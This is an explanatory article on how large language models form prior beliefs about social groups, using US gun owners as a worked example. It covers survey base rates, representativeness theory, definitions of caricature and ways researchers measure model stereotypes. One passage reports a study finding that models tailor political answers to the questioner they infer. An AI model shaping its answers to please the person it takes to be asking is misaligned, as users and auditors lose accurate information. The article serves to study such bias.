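# Language models' prior beliefs about social groups: the skew of training text and the measurement of caricature

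## What a model assumes about a group before it is told anything else

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one word at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People write constantly about Democrats, nurses, immigrants and pensioners, and a model that has learned to continue their writing has also learned assumptions about each group. These assumptions appear when someone asks for a character, a description or an imagined survey answer and specifies only the group. Researchers in computer science and social psychology study what the assumptions are, how well they match the real groups, and where they are exaggerated.

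The request "Describe a typical American gun owner" specifies only that the person is American and owns a gun. A description of any length also needs the owner's gender, age, region, reason for having the gun, and probably political party. Whatever the answer includes about these comes from the model. A cautious chatbot may reply that gun owners vary a lot, but it has to choose such details when the user asks for a short story about one.

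The choices can be very lopsided. In an experiment in *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people using only answers to a personality test. LLaMa3.2-3B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, produced no women in ten trial populations. The larger LLaMa3.1-70B made 22 percent of its people female. That share rose to 30 percent or fell to 5 percent depending on which personality traits the experimenters pushed to an extreme. Each model's results barely varied between trials, which suggests a stable assumption rather than chance.

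### From text to probabilities

Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses a very large collection of text. For GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, it contained 250 billion words, according to the 2023 Stanford HAI article *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*. The model receives the start of a passage, such as "The gun owner locked the rifle in", and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually followed slightly more probable. It repeats this for each word in the collection.

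The penalty for each guess is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next word. Suppose that 80 of every 100 passages with this opening continue with "his" and 20 with "her" (the numbers are invented). A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.50. The average rises to 0.69 for a model that splits them evenly, and to 0.93 for one that exaggerates the pattern by giving "his" 0.99. The average is always lowest when the probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Pre-training therefore does not reward a model for exaggerating beyond what people wrote, though that may already be an exaggeration. In practice, the match is only approximate, because hardly any sentence recurs often enough for its continuations to be counted and the model has to generalise from similar ones.

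At this point developers have a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the classic version, hired annotators mark the model's answers as good or bad, and further training makes answers like the good ones more probable. The opinions of the annotators and the company can influence the model this way. The Stanford HAI article reports that models trained only on internet text leaned towards the views of less educated, lower-income or conservative people, while those tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and better-off people. These 2023 findings concern the opinions the models gave as their own, and the models' beliefs about gun owners did not necessarily change with them.

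### What "prior" means

In statistics, a prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence at hand. Similarly, a model's prior about a group is the set of probabilities it assigns to the traits or opinions of the group's members when the prompt, the text it receives, specifies only the group. This is written P(trait | group), the probability of the trait given the group. One model might put P(Republican | gun owner) at 0.7 and another at 0.95. Adding details to the prompt should change this probability. For example, it should fall close to zero if we add that the gun owner canvasses for Democratic candidates in Boston.

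There is some theory behind the borrowed word. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and manner, which they treat as a hidden "concept". A model that predicts such documents well behaves as if it first worked out from the prompt which concept is in play and then continued accordingly:

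P(next words | prompt) = Σ P(next words | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts.

In the running example, the concepts might be campaign coverage, hunting magazines and court reports. Suppose the words "gun owner" point to these with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the owner in each kind of document is a Republican with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively (these numbers are also invented). The prior is then 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. It would rise if campaign coverage made up more of the mix, even if no gun owner changed party.

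Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on a small synthetic dataset, so applying their findings to a commercial chatbot requires extrapolation. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) extrapolate openly in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They treat the knowledge in GPT-4's fixed weights as a prior distribution and list the Bayesian reading of the model as an assumption. The definition above applies even if that assumption is false, because it refers only to the probabilities a model produces, not to how it produces them. Researchers in this field also use "belief" to refer only to those probabilities.

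A model's prior about a group always depends on how the model is asked, so one model can give two different pictures. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared models' survey answers about who performs a role with whom they cast in that role when writing media content, for India, Kenya and Nigeria among other settings. The survey answers followed each country's gender pattern, while the casting skewed male.

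### The model's opinion, the owners' opinions, and the owners

A model's priors about gun owners are its estimates of who they are, by sex, party, region and so on, and of how they would answer a question such as whether the government should ban assault-style weapons. These two estimates are easily confused with each other and with the model's own opinion, which is the answer it gives to the same question when no group is mentioned.

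Much of the early research measured the model's own opinions. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) recounts findings from this research that ChatGPT 3.5 gave typically left-leaning answers on gun rights. But *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) presents evidence that such answers depend on who the model takes the questioner to be. When asked which answer a questioner with no stated identity would prefer, models picked the one typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time. Introducing the questioner as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American changed the answers only slightly, while partisan cues changed them much more.

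OpinionQA, which the Stanford team built from nearly 1,500 Pew survey questions, measures a model's own opinions separately from its estimates of a group's opinions. Its "representativeness" score compares the model's default answers with those of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Its "steerability" score measures how well the model reproduces a group's answers when the prompt tells it to speak as a member. A model could score badly on representativeness and well on steerability. For example, it might favour a ban on assault-style weapons when asked, but still report correctly that most gun owners do not.

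A person's demographics and ideology only partly predict their opinions. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, had a GPT-3 model predict how individual respondents answered Pew questions on guns and 14 other topics. With no information about the person, it matched the exact answer 43 percent of the time. Adding demographics and ideology raised that to 47 percent, and adding the person's eight most relevant earlier opinions raised it to 54 percent. So a model could get the party make-up of gun owners right and still get their views wrong, for instance by predicting that every Republican owner opposes every restriction.

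### Three yardsticks

Whether a prior is wrong depends on what it is compared with. One standard is the base rate, the real share of a group's members who have the trait, as surveys or official statistics estimate it. Because a model learns from text, another is how often the training text links the group and the trait. The skew of the training text is the gap between the two. Part of that gap comes from reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention what is notable and leave out what is ordinary, and part comes from whose writing is included and the political leanings of those writers. The link in the text usually has some basis in reality, however. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) gives the example of a model that associates "woman" with "homemaker", which reflects a historical pattern as well as the texts that recorded it.

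People's beliefs about the group are the remaining point of comparison, and they can differ from both of the others. Gun owners and non-owners alike underestimate how many owners support gun safety policies, according to *Correcting misperceptions of gun policy support can foster intergroup cooperation between gun owners and non-gun owners*. The misperception also makes owners less willing to voice their opinions on those policies in public. If that holds online, owners who support the policies write about them less than their numbers would suggest, and the mistaken belief skews the training text.

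*Political violence, racial violence, and new gun ownership* draws on the 2023 National Survey of Gun Policy, in which 84 percent of gun owners supported background checks for all gun sales. If only half of the training passages about gun owners' views on these checks showed owners in favour, and the average American guessed 60 percent, a model that answered 50 percent would match its training text exactly but fall 10 points below the popular guess and 34 points below the survey figure. Whether to call its answer a caricature, an exaggeration of what really sets a group apart, depends on which of these figures it is compared with.

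### What surveys find about gun owners

The United States has no official register of gun owners, so the base rates come from polls. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about Americans and guns* (2024) relies on a June 2023 survey in which 32 percent of adults said they personally owned a gun. Gallup's *Gun Ownership Rates Have Spiked Among Republican Women* pools six years of polls to estimate ownership in smaller groups.

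| Share who personally own a gun | Pew Research Center, 2023 | Gallup, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 47% |
| Democrats | 20% | 19% |
| Men | 40% | 43% |
| Women | 25% | 20% |
| White / Black / Hispanic / Asian | 38% / 24% / 20% / 10% | – |
| South / East | – | 40% / 19% |
| Rural areas | 47% | 51% |
| Urban areas (Gallup: big cities) | 20% | 20% |

Pew's party figures include independents who lean towards a party. The overall level has hardly changed since then. Burton and Radcliffe (2026) report in *Why the assault weapons debate isn't going anywhere* that Gallup's October 2026 poll put it at 31 percent. But YouGov (2026) found only 20 percent among adult citizens in April that year, so the benchmark itself is somewhat uncertain.

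Sex predicts gun ownership better than party does, though party dominates the public argument about guns. When Gallup considered many characteristics at once, the odds that a man owned a gun were 3.1 times those of a woman, while being a Republican made ownership 1.5 times more likely. In the Pew survey, 72 percent of owners cited protection as a major reason for owning a gun, 32 percent cited hunting, and 30 percent cited sport shooting.

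Gun owners' opinions are more mixed than their reputation suggests. In Pew Research Center's *Americans views of specific gun policy proposals* (2023), 87 percent of owners and 89 percent of non-owners favoured keeping people with mental illnesses from buying guns, and 68 percent of owners would raise the minimum age for buying a gun to 21. The two groups differed on banning assault-style weapons, which 43 percent of owners and 77 percent of non-owners supported, and on letting people carry concealed guns in more places, which 68 percent of owners and 31 percent of non-owners supported. But only 41 percent of owners wanted to allow concealed carry without a permit.

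### From ownership rates to the party of owners

That 45 percent of Republicans own a gun is a fact about Republicans, P(owner | Republican). A portrait of a gun owner needs the reverse, P(Republican | owner), and people easily mistake the one for the other. Bayes' rule converts between them:

P(Republican | owner) = P(owner | Republican) × P(Republican) / P(owner)

Calculating what share of gun owners are Republicans also requires the size of each party. Nadeem (2026), in *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*, reports that the public was about evenly split between the parties from 2022 to 2025, counting leaners, a period that includes the date of the Pew survey. Leaving out the few who lean neither way, a group of 1,000 adults would therefore have about 500 on each side. If 45 percent of the Republicans and 20 percent of the Democrats own a gun, there are 225 Republican owners and 100 Democratic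 owners. Together they are 32.5 percent of the adults, close to the 32 percent Pew measured. Republicans make up about 69 percent of the owners (225/325) and Democrats about 31 percent, although fewer than half of Republicans own a gun.

Pew's policy questions can be used to check the Democratic share of gun owners. A ban on high-capacity magazines was supported by 73 percent of Democratic owners, 31 percent of Republican owners and 45 percent of owners overall. If *d* is the Democratic share, then 73*d* + 31(1 − *d*) = 45, which gives *d* = 0.33. The same calculation for arming teachers, which 34, 85 and 69 percent of these groups supported, gives 0.31.

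The party makeup of gun owners depends on how one counts independents. Gallup's ownership rates treat them as a separate group, and its October 2024 poll found 29 percent Republicans, 32 percent Democrats and 37 percent independents, according to Bearing Arms' *Gallup Survey of Gun Owners Offers (Mostly) Good News for 2A Supporters* (2024). Republican owners are then 0.29 × 0.47 = 13.6 percent of all adults, and Democratic owners 0.32 × 0.19 = 6.1 percent. Since 31 percent of adults own a gun, 44 percent of owners are Republicans, 20 percent are Democrats, and 36 percent are independents or others. A model that made 70 percent of its gun owners Republican would be about right by Pew's count but 26 points too high by Gallup's.

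The same rule works for sex. If men and women each make up half of adults, Pew's rates imply that 40/65, or 62 percent, of owners are men. A model that gave its typical owner the most common value of each trait would describe a Republican man who keeps a gun for protection. Each of these traits applies to a majority of owners, but if the three were independent, all of them together would apply to 0.69 × 0.62 × 0.72 = 31 percent.

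## Stereotype, caricature, flattening and misportrayal

The picture of gun owners as Republican men who keep a gun for protection is a stereotype, a generalised belief about what the members of a group are like. A stereotype is not necessarily wrong, but if seven in ten of the gun owners a model invented fit this description, the model would be wrong about how common such owners are. It would make a different error if all the owners it invented sounded alike. These errors need separate names because a model can make one without the others.

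A stereotype may be accurate, exaggerated or false. Pew Research Center's *America's Complex Relationship With Guns*, which reports a 2017 survey, found that 19 percent of U.S. gun owners belonged to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. A model would have an accurate stereotype if 19 percent of the gun owners it invented were members, and an exaggerated one if 60 percent were. In Pew's *For Most U.S. Gun Owners, Protection Is the Main Reason* (2023), 38 percent of owners and 73 percent of non-owners said it was too easy to obtain a gun legally. A model would have a false stereotype if the owners it invented said this more often than the non-owners.

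Flattening within a group makes its members too similar. When Pew asked gun owners in 2017 how important owning a gun was to their identity, 25 percent answered "very", 25 percent "somewhat", 30 percent "not too" and 20 percent "not at all". On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), the average is 2.55 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.07. Suppose a model simulated these owners, and half answered "somewhat" and half "not too". Their average of 2.5 would be almost right, but the standard deviation would be only 0.5. The model would not have exaggerated anything, but it would have left out the owners who care a great deal and those who do not care at all.

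Flattening between groups portrays different groups as more alike than they are. If a model estimated that 66 percent of both gun owners and non-owners favoured a ban on assault-style weapons, it would be about right for adults as a whole. But it would hide the gap between the real figures, 43 percent for owners and 77 percent for non-owners.

Misportrayal means describing a group as outsiders see it rather than as its members describe themselves. In Pew's 2023 survey, 12 percent of gun owners worried about having a gun in the home, and 81 percent felt safer for owning one. Among people who lived with someone else's gun, 27 percent worried and 57 percent felt safer. A model that answered as a gun owner and emphasized the fear of an accident would misportray owners by attributing to them a worry that is more common among people who live with someone else's gun.

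Caricature depends on how a group compares with other groups. A theory of stereotypes from economics defines that comparison precisely.

### Representative traits

The economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, build on an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A trait is representative of a group when it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if few members have it. The measure is a ratio:

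R(t) = P(t | G) / P(t | not G)

Here *t* is the trait, G is the group, and "not G" is whatever group people compare it with, often everyone else. According to the theory, representative traits come to mind first and people therefore give them too much weight. One of the formulas that Bordalo and colleagues propose for the resulting belief is

believed P(t | G) = P(t | G) × R(t)^θ / Σ P(s | G) × R(s)^θ, summed over all the alternatives *s*.

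The parameter θ (theta), which is zero or more, sets the strength of the distortion. At θ = 0 every weight equals 1, so the belief matches the base rate. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In Pew's 2017 survey, 35 percent of gun owners and 8 percent of non-owners at least sometimes visited websites about guns, hunting or other shooting sports. R is 35/8 = 4.38 for visiting such sites and 65/92 = 0.71 for not visiting them. At θ = 1, the weights are 0.35 × 4.38 = 1.53 for visiting and 0.65 × 0.71 = 0.46 for not visiting, so the believed share of visitors is 1.53/(1.53 + 0.46), or 77 percent. At θ = 0.5 it is 57 percent. In both cases, someone whose beliefs followed the formula would think that most owners visit such sites, although about two thirds do not.

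The table repeats the calculation for four other answers from Pew's polls.

| | Owners | Non-owners | R | Believed share of owners, θ = 0.5 | Believed share of owners, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep people with mental illnesses from buying guns | 87% | 89% | 0.98 | 86% | 85% |
| Consider the right to own guns essential to their freedom | 74% | 35% | 2.1 | 87% | 94% |
| Say that all or most of their friends own guns | 49% | 10% | 4.9 | 74% | 89% |
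| Visit websites about guns or hunting | 35% | 8% | 4.4 | 57% | 77% |
| Report a past gunshot injury | 6% | 2% | 3.0 | 10% | 17% |

The most widespread opinion in the table is not representative of owners, because non-owners share it. Owners are three times as likely as other people to have had a gunshot injury, but 94 percent of them have never had one. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of Florida, which Americans associate with the elderly. Only about 17 percent of its residents are over 65, and far more are between 19 and 44, but Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of elderly people. The Irish are similarly associated with red hair, though only about 10 percent of them have it. The theory predicts the worst errors in such cases, where two groups are much alike and differ most in something rare. Ethnic stereotypes about crime and terrorism fit this description,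 since most people in every group are honest and peaceful.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the formula also shows which views are underestimated. In 2023, 38 percent of gun owners told Pew that guns were too easy to obtain legally, 48 percent said it was about right, and 14 percent said guns were too hard to obtain. Among non-owners, the figures were 73, 20 and 6 percent. At θ = 1, the believed figures for owners become 12, 69 and 19 percent, so the believed share of owners who think guns are too easy to obtain is more than two thirds too low.

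This mistake differs from confusing P(Republican | owner) with P(owner | Republican). Red-haired people are common enough worldwide that hardly any are Irish. Someone who confused P(Irish | red hair) with P(red hair | Irish) would therefore guess that almost no Irish people have red hair, but the stereotype is that many do.

The believed share also depends on the comparison group. According to Pew Research Center's *Key takeaways on Americans’ views of guns and gun ownership*, 61 percent of Republicans without a gun considered the right to own one essential to their freedom. If we compare gun owners with Republicans without guns instead of with all non-owners, R falls from 2.1 to 1.2 and the believed share at θ = 1 falls from 94 to 84 percent, even though the owners are the same people. If language models behaved this way, they would portray gun owners as more extreme when asked to contrast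 them with all non-owners than when asked to contrast them with Republicans without guns.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this dependence with groups that nobody has prejudices about. They showed 301 participants 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore T-shirts of one colour and 12 wore another. In one condition, the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers. In the other, the boys' 12 less common shirts were a third colour, so each group had a colour the other lacked. The share of participants who wrongly named the less common colour as the most common rose from 35 percent in the first condition to 46 percent in the second. The effect averaged 9 percentage points across six samples with 741 participants, but it was reversed in one sample. The researchers also examined surveys in which Americans guessed the views of Democrats and Republicans.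 The guesses exaggerated real differences, especially on issues where one party had highly representative positions.

There is decent evidence for the mechanism in people, but the theory does not fix the value of θ, and researchers often have to choose the comparison group themselves. Bordalo and colleagues also accept that people recall some things simply because they are frequent or recent.

The formula does rule out beliefs that reverse a real difference between groups. For a yes-or-no trait, it raises the believed share when the trait is more common in the group than outside it and lowers the share when the trait is less common. This is the kernel-of-truth hypothesis, which Bordalo and colleagues take from the psychologists Charles Judd and Bernadette Park. It holds that a stereotype points in the direction of a real group difference, even when it exaggerates that difference. A belief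 that gun owners are more likely than non-owners to think guns are too easy to buy would count against the hypothesis, because the real difference runs the other way. So would a belief in a trait that no member has, because multiplying a share of zero still gives zero. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, which applies the same ratio to models' answers about American parties, acknowledges that some stereotypes come from propaganda or deliberate misinformation and have no basis in fact.

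### What makes a portrait a caricature

The standard definition of caricature comes from the study of drawings. Perkins (1975), in *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition*, called it "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". A drawing exaggerates when the subject's true measurement lies between the norm and the measurement in the drawing. A norm is individuating if some people fall above it and others below, as with average nose length. Every nose is longer than zero, so a cartoonist who lengthens every nose exaggerates relative to zero without caricaturing anybody.

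Perkins's definition also applies to groups. In 2017, 35 percent of gun owners visited gun websites, compared with about 16 percent of all adults (combining Pew's figures for owners and non-owners). A portrait in which 77 percent of owners visit them is a caricature, because the true figure lies between the norm and the portrait's figure. A figure of 20 percent would understate what is distinctive about owners, and 5 percent would be on the wrong side of the norm. Any belief about a yes-or-no trait that the formula produces with θ above zero is therefore a caricature, provided that the groups really differ.

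A wholly false picture is not a caricature. For Perkins, a caricature contains both a false description and a true one. The literal description, that this man's nose is three inches long, is false, and everyone knows it. The other, that his nose is long as noses go, is true, and it allows viewers to recognise him. A drawing that gives a long nose to a short-nosed man may be funny, but viewers would not recognise him from it. Nor would they recognise gun owners from a portrait of them as mostly Democratic women in big cities who want stricter laws. Toning down a caricature can correct it, but a wholly false portrait has to be reversed.

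Perkins noticed that viewers who recognise the features they can check in a caricature tend to believe the ones they can't. He thought that Nazi cartoons of Jews exploited this by drawing meanness into the faces. Similarly, a reader who knows that most gun owners are men and that many live in the countryside might accept a portrait of them that includes these facts along with an invented detail about their tempers.

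*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) adapted the definition to language models. It treats a simulated person as a caricature when the group's defining characteristics replace a meaningful response to the topic. Asked to comment on computers and electronics, GPT-4 discussed the topic when speaking as "a person" but concentrated on issues of identity when speaking as a nonbinary person. Similarly, the gun owner in our example would be a caricature if he answered a question about laptops by defending the Second Amendment. He would not be one merely for mentioning his own guns in a discussion of gun laws, although that would also distinguish him from the average person. Cheng and colleagues score exaggeration against the model's own default answers, whereas Perkins's definition requires the true measurement of the subject. Their score can therefore show that group characteristics dominate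 an answer, but not whether real members would have answered differently.

Cheng and colleagues also worry that caricatures make a group look homogeneous. Exaggeration and homogeneity often occur together, including in people's judgments. *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* compared people's judgments of groups with the self-ratings of randomly chosen members. People underestimated the variety of groups they did not belong to more than that of their own, and overestimated how closely those groups' members fitted the stereotype. But exaggeration can also add variety. When 35 percent of gun owners visit gun websites but the believed share is 57 percent, the imagined owners are more evenly divided than the real ones. Bordalo and colleagues similarly describe people who think of immigrants as either unskilled or very highly skilled and forget the many in between.

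### Equal treatment or base rates

So far, survey figures have served as the truth about a group. Much research on bias instead uses the standard that a model should treat all groups alike. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) distinguish an ideal reference, which people set, from an empirical reference, which comes from real-world data. They had four models invent profiles of people and compared the profiles with both references.

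A model can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Given only a first name, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini made 499 of 500 men and all 500 women liberals. It treated the sexes almost identically, but the profiles were very inaccurate, since the study's effect sizes imply that about 26 percent of real men and 39 percent of real women are liberals. Another model, command-r-plus, failed both standards. When the prompt stated the person's sex, it made 70 percent of men and 18 percent of women conservatives, compared with implied real shares of roughly 28 and 25 percent. It greatly exaggerated a small real difference, which is what Perkins meant by caricature.

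The case for equal treatment is strongest where the group should not matter. Wang and colleagues cite research on AI-written reference letters, which credited male candidates more often with "leadership" and "ability" and described female candidates more often as "communal". No statistic about men and women in general could justify this, because a reference letter concerns one candidate's record. Base rates may also reflect past discrimination, and a model that repeats them could help prolong it. Many traits also have no measurable base rate. *The Psychology of Prejudice and Discrimination*, a 2009 textbook that Heterodox Academy quotes critically, objects that research on stereotype accuracy has to assume an objective way to assess a group's characteristics, which is often hard to find. For example, Pew can count the gun owners who belong to the National Rifle Association, but it is much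 harder to count those who are "aggressive".

Equal treatment would require a model to give gun owners and non-owners the same opinions on gun policy, which would make its answers useless to anyone asking how owners would react to a proposed law. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that, without real-world figures, it is hard to tell whether an association is biased or simply representative of the group.

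Some psychologists go further in defence of base rates and argue that ordinary people know them fairly well. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, call the accuracy of stereotypes one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology, and they object to defining stereotypes as inaccurate. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, argues that this definition would require researchers to prove a belief wrong before calling it a stereotype. Since they have rarely done so, few known stereotypes would be left. *On the Pervasiveness and Logical Incoherence of Defining Stereotypes as Inaccurate* adds that social scientists cannot define beliefs about groups as inaccurate and then exempt their own.

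These are good arguments about the word, but they don't settle how accurate people's beliefs are. The psychologist David Schneider, whom Bordalo and colleagues quote, reviewed the evidence in 2004 and concluded only that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". Bordalo and colleagues report that many studies find roughly accurate beliefs about race and gender, while others find that people overstate or understate the differences. The evidence of exaggeration is clearer for beliefs about age and politics. Beliefs about gun ownership probably belong with these, because the subject is so political in the United States.

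Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as accurate. Researchers can check whether people's estimates rise and fall with the true figures, or how far each estimate is from the truth. If someone believed all five percentages in the θ = 1 column of the table above, their estimates would have a correlation of 0.82 with the true shares, where 1 is a perfect match, and a researcher might well report an accurate stereotype. Yet this person would overstate four of the five traits by between 11 and 42 points. The same beliefs can support both Jussim's side and the theory of exaggeration. The 2009 textbook adds that people may estimate a group's percentages well and still misjudge how much its members vary.

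For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, and the researchers looked for others that then appeared at least twice as often as in the model's stories overall. This measure resembles the representativeness ratio, but it uses only the model's own stories, so the researchers didn't have to choose a reference at the start. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether it was frequent in reality. The association between old age and retirement counted as benign, while the one between being Jewish and working in finance, found in 12 of the 23 models, counted as harmful.

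Asking participants about harm and frequency separately is an improvement, because an association can be both accurate and harmful, as Wang and colleagues also note. But the participants' beliefs about frequency are themselves stereotypes and cannot replace a base rate.

### An accurate prior and a Democratic gun owner

Suppose a model estimates, in line with Pew's figures, that a gun owner has a 69 percent chance of being a Republican, and it must guess the party of an owner who is in fact a Democrat. The model's prior matches the empirical reference but fails the standard of equal treatment, because the same figures would give a non-owner only a 41 percent chance of being a Republican.

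Under either standard, the model can still guess this owner's party wrong. If it picks a party at random with the correct probabilities, it will be right about 57 percent of owners (0.69² + 0.31²). If it ignores gun ownership and picks each party half the time, it will be right about 50 percent. Answering "Republican" every time is the most accurate strategy, at 69 percent, but it gives the worst picture of the group because it leaves out every Democratic owner. A model that always gives the most likely answer about each person will therefore flatten the group even when its prior is correct.

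More information about the individual does help. If our gun owner mentions that he supports a ban on high-capacity magazines, as 73 percent of Democratic owners but only 31 percent of Republican owners do, the probability that he is a Republican falls from 69 percent to (0.69 × 0.31)/(0.69 × 0.31 + 0.31 × 0.73), or 49 percent. A model that stayed at 69 percent would misjudge him, however well its prior matched the surveys. Jussim and colleagues likewise treat whether a stereotype is accurate and whether people can use it rationally to judge an individual as separate questions.

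A supporter of equal treatment could still object to using the prior before any such information arrives. Chatbots can remember earlier conversations, and Wang and colleagues worry that bias may follow once a model has learned or inferred things about its user. If a chatbot slanted its news summaries to please a Republican whenever it knew a user owned a gun, about three in ten gun owners would get summaries meant for somebody else, and the other seven might not want slanted news either. A more accurate prior would not answer this objection, which is about how the chatbot uses the prior. Base rates are the right standard when a model describes gun owners or predicts how they will answer a poll, but equal treatment is the better standard when it writes a reference for one of them or summarises the news.

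## Ways to draw out a model's prior

To compare a model's picture of gun owners with the surveys, researchers need figures from the model. In principle, they can use its next-word probabilities, which anyone running an open model can read directly. But a model can express one trait in many ways ("Republican", "GOP voter", "lifelong conservative"), and some commercial chatbots do not reveal their probabilities. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to get these figures.

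### Matched sentences

Early tests compared the probabilities of sentences that differ by a word or two. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had American crowdworkers write sentences with a gap and three words to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the stereotypical word was "soft", the opposite was "determined", and the nonsensical word "fish" was included to test whether the model gave meaningful words a higher probability. A model's stereotype score is the share of items on which it gives the stereotypical word a higher probability than the opposite, and the ideal score is 50 percent. CrowS-Pairs (2020) keeps the trait and changes the group, as in "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". It compares the probabilities of the words the two sentences share.

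These tests take little compute and also work on base models, which are bad at following instructions. But a sentence can be probable for reasons unrelated to the group. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) put other groups into the StereoSet sentences, for example men in place of women. On the gender items, the stereotypical word was more probable 71 percent of the time for the original group and 64 percent of the time for the control group. So 14 of the 21 points above the ideal of 50 percent had little to do with which group the sentence named. Word frequency is part of the explanation, since it correlated with the scores at 0.28 to 0.41. "Lazy" is a more common word than "diligent", so a model may find "All gun owners are lazy" more probable than "All gun owners are diligent", and may do the same for teachers. The control groups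 did score consistently lower, which suggests that the stereotypes had some effect too.

Comparing groups instead of traits can also mislead. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) measured the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) in Llama-3.1-8B, where scores closer to zero mean a more probable phrase. "Good at math" scored −2.82 for girls and −3.15 for boys, which suggests the model associates girls with mathematical ability. But "bad at math" also scored higher for girls, at −2.78 versus −3.26 for boys, which suggests the opposite. The researchers found such contradictions in 17 to 30 percent of the stereotypes they tested.

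They correct for this by using all four sentences. If "good" and "bad" are the only possible endings, their formula gives "good" a probability of 53 percent for boys and 49 percent for girls, so the model does associate boys with mathematical ability, but only slightly. They also average the result over up to 20 paraphrases of each stereotype.

The test covers only the traits that someone thought to include. Its ideal score of 50 percent also represents equal treatment rather than agreement with base rates. About 62 percent of gun owners are men, so a model that assigned equal probability to "he" and "she" for a gun owner would get a perfect score and still have the wrong prior.

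### Completed sentences

The model can also supply the trait itself. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, gave models questions such as "Why are old people so bad with ___?" and kept the 200 most probable words. They then ranked each word by

log [P(word | question about the group) / P(word | same question with the group left blank)]

This is close to the representativeness ratio that Bordalo and colleagues use. For old people, the top four answers were memory, math, money and children before the re-ranking, and memory, alcohol, technology and dates after it. Math and money dropped out because they are likely answers for almost any group.

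Choenni and colleagues compared the models' answers with the completions that search engines suggest for the same questions. The suggestions come from popular searches and may reveal stereotypes that people would not admit to in a survey. Those for conservatives included "angry", "controlling" and "racist". But Google turns suggestions off for groups that are often targets of abuse, and most of the offensive suggestions came from Yahoo. The comparison therefore depends partly on each company's filters, and it measures popular belief rather than the base rate.

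The question also implies that the group is unusual. People rarely ask why gun owners are so ordinary, so a model will probably complete the question with something extreme even if its other writing about them is balanced. The method is good at finding stereotypes that nobody thought to test, but it does not measure the model's estimate of how many gun owners are angry.

### Descriptions and invented profiles

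Researchers can ask a chatbot to write a full description of a person from a given group. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with instructions such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions of 15 groups and looked for words that were significantly more common for one group than for the "unmarked" groups, which English speakers tend to treat as the default (here white people and men). This method picks up flattering clichés, such as the resilience of women, that lists of known stereotypes miss. The models' descriptions also contained more stereotypes than those that crowdworkers had written of themselves and of imagined others in response to the same kind of instruction.

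By design, the comparison leaves out whatever a group shares with the default. The instruction also encourages the model to write about identity. A chatbot told to imagine being a gun owner and describe itself will surely mention guns, while a real gun owner might start with his job or his children.

Stories avoid some of this. Le Jeune and colleagues put their characters in everyday situations such as a job interview, then had three other models extract from each story the 18 characteristics that the prompt had left open. But some of a model's tendencies apply to everyone it invents. In *The Personality Trap*, people invented without any demographic information were on average 28 to 32 years old. So if a model's gun owners had an average age of 30, that might not be specific to gun owners. Researchers need to compare them with the characters the model invents when the prompt does not mention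 guns.

Errors can also build up as a profile gets longer. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as the model wrote more of the profile. In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election, one type of model-written profile produced a Democratic sweep.

### Survey questions

Survey questions are useful because real answers already exist for comparison. Usually, a persona prompt tells the model to answer as, for example, a gun owner, and a single-answer prompt then asks it to choose one answer to a question such as whether to ban assault-style weapons. A distribution prompt instead asks what percentage of gun owners would choose each option. When the model's probabilities are available, researchers can also read how likely it is to pick each option's letter, as *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* did for OpinionQA.

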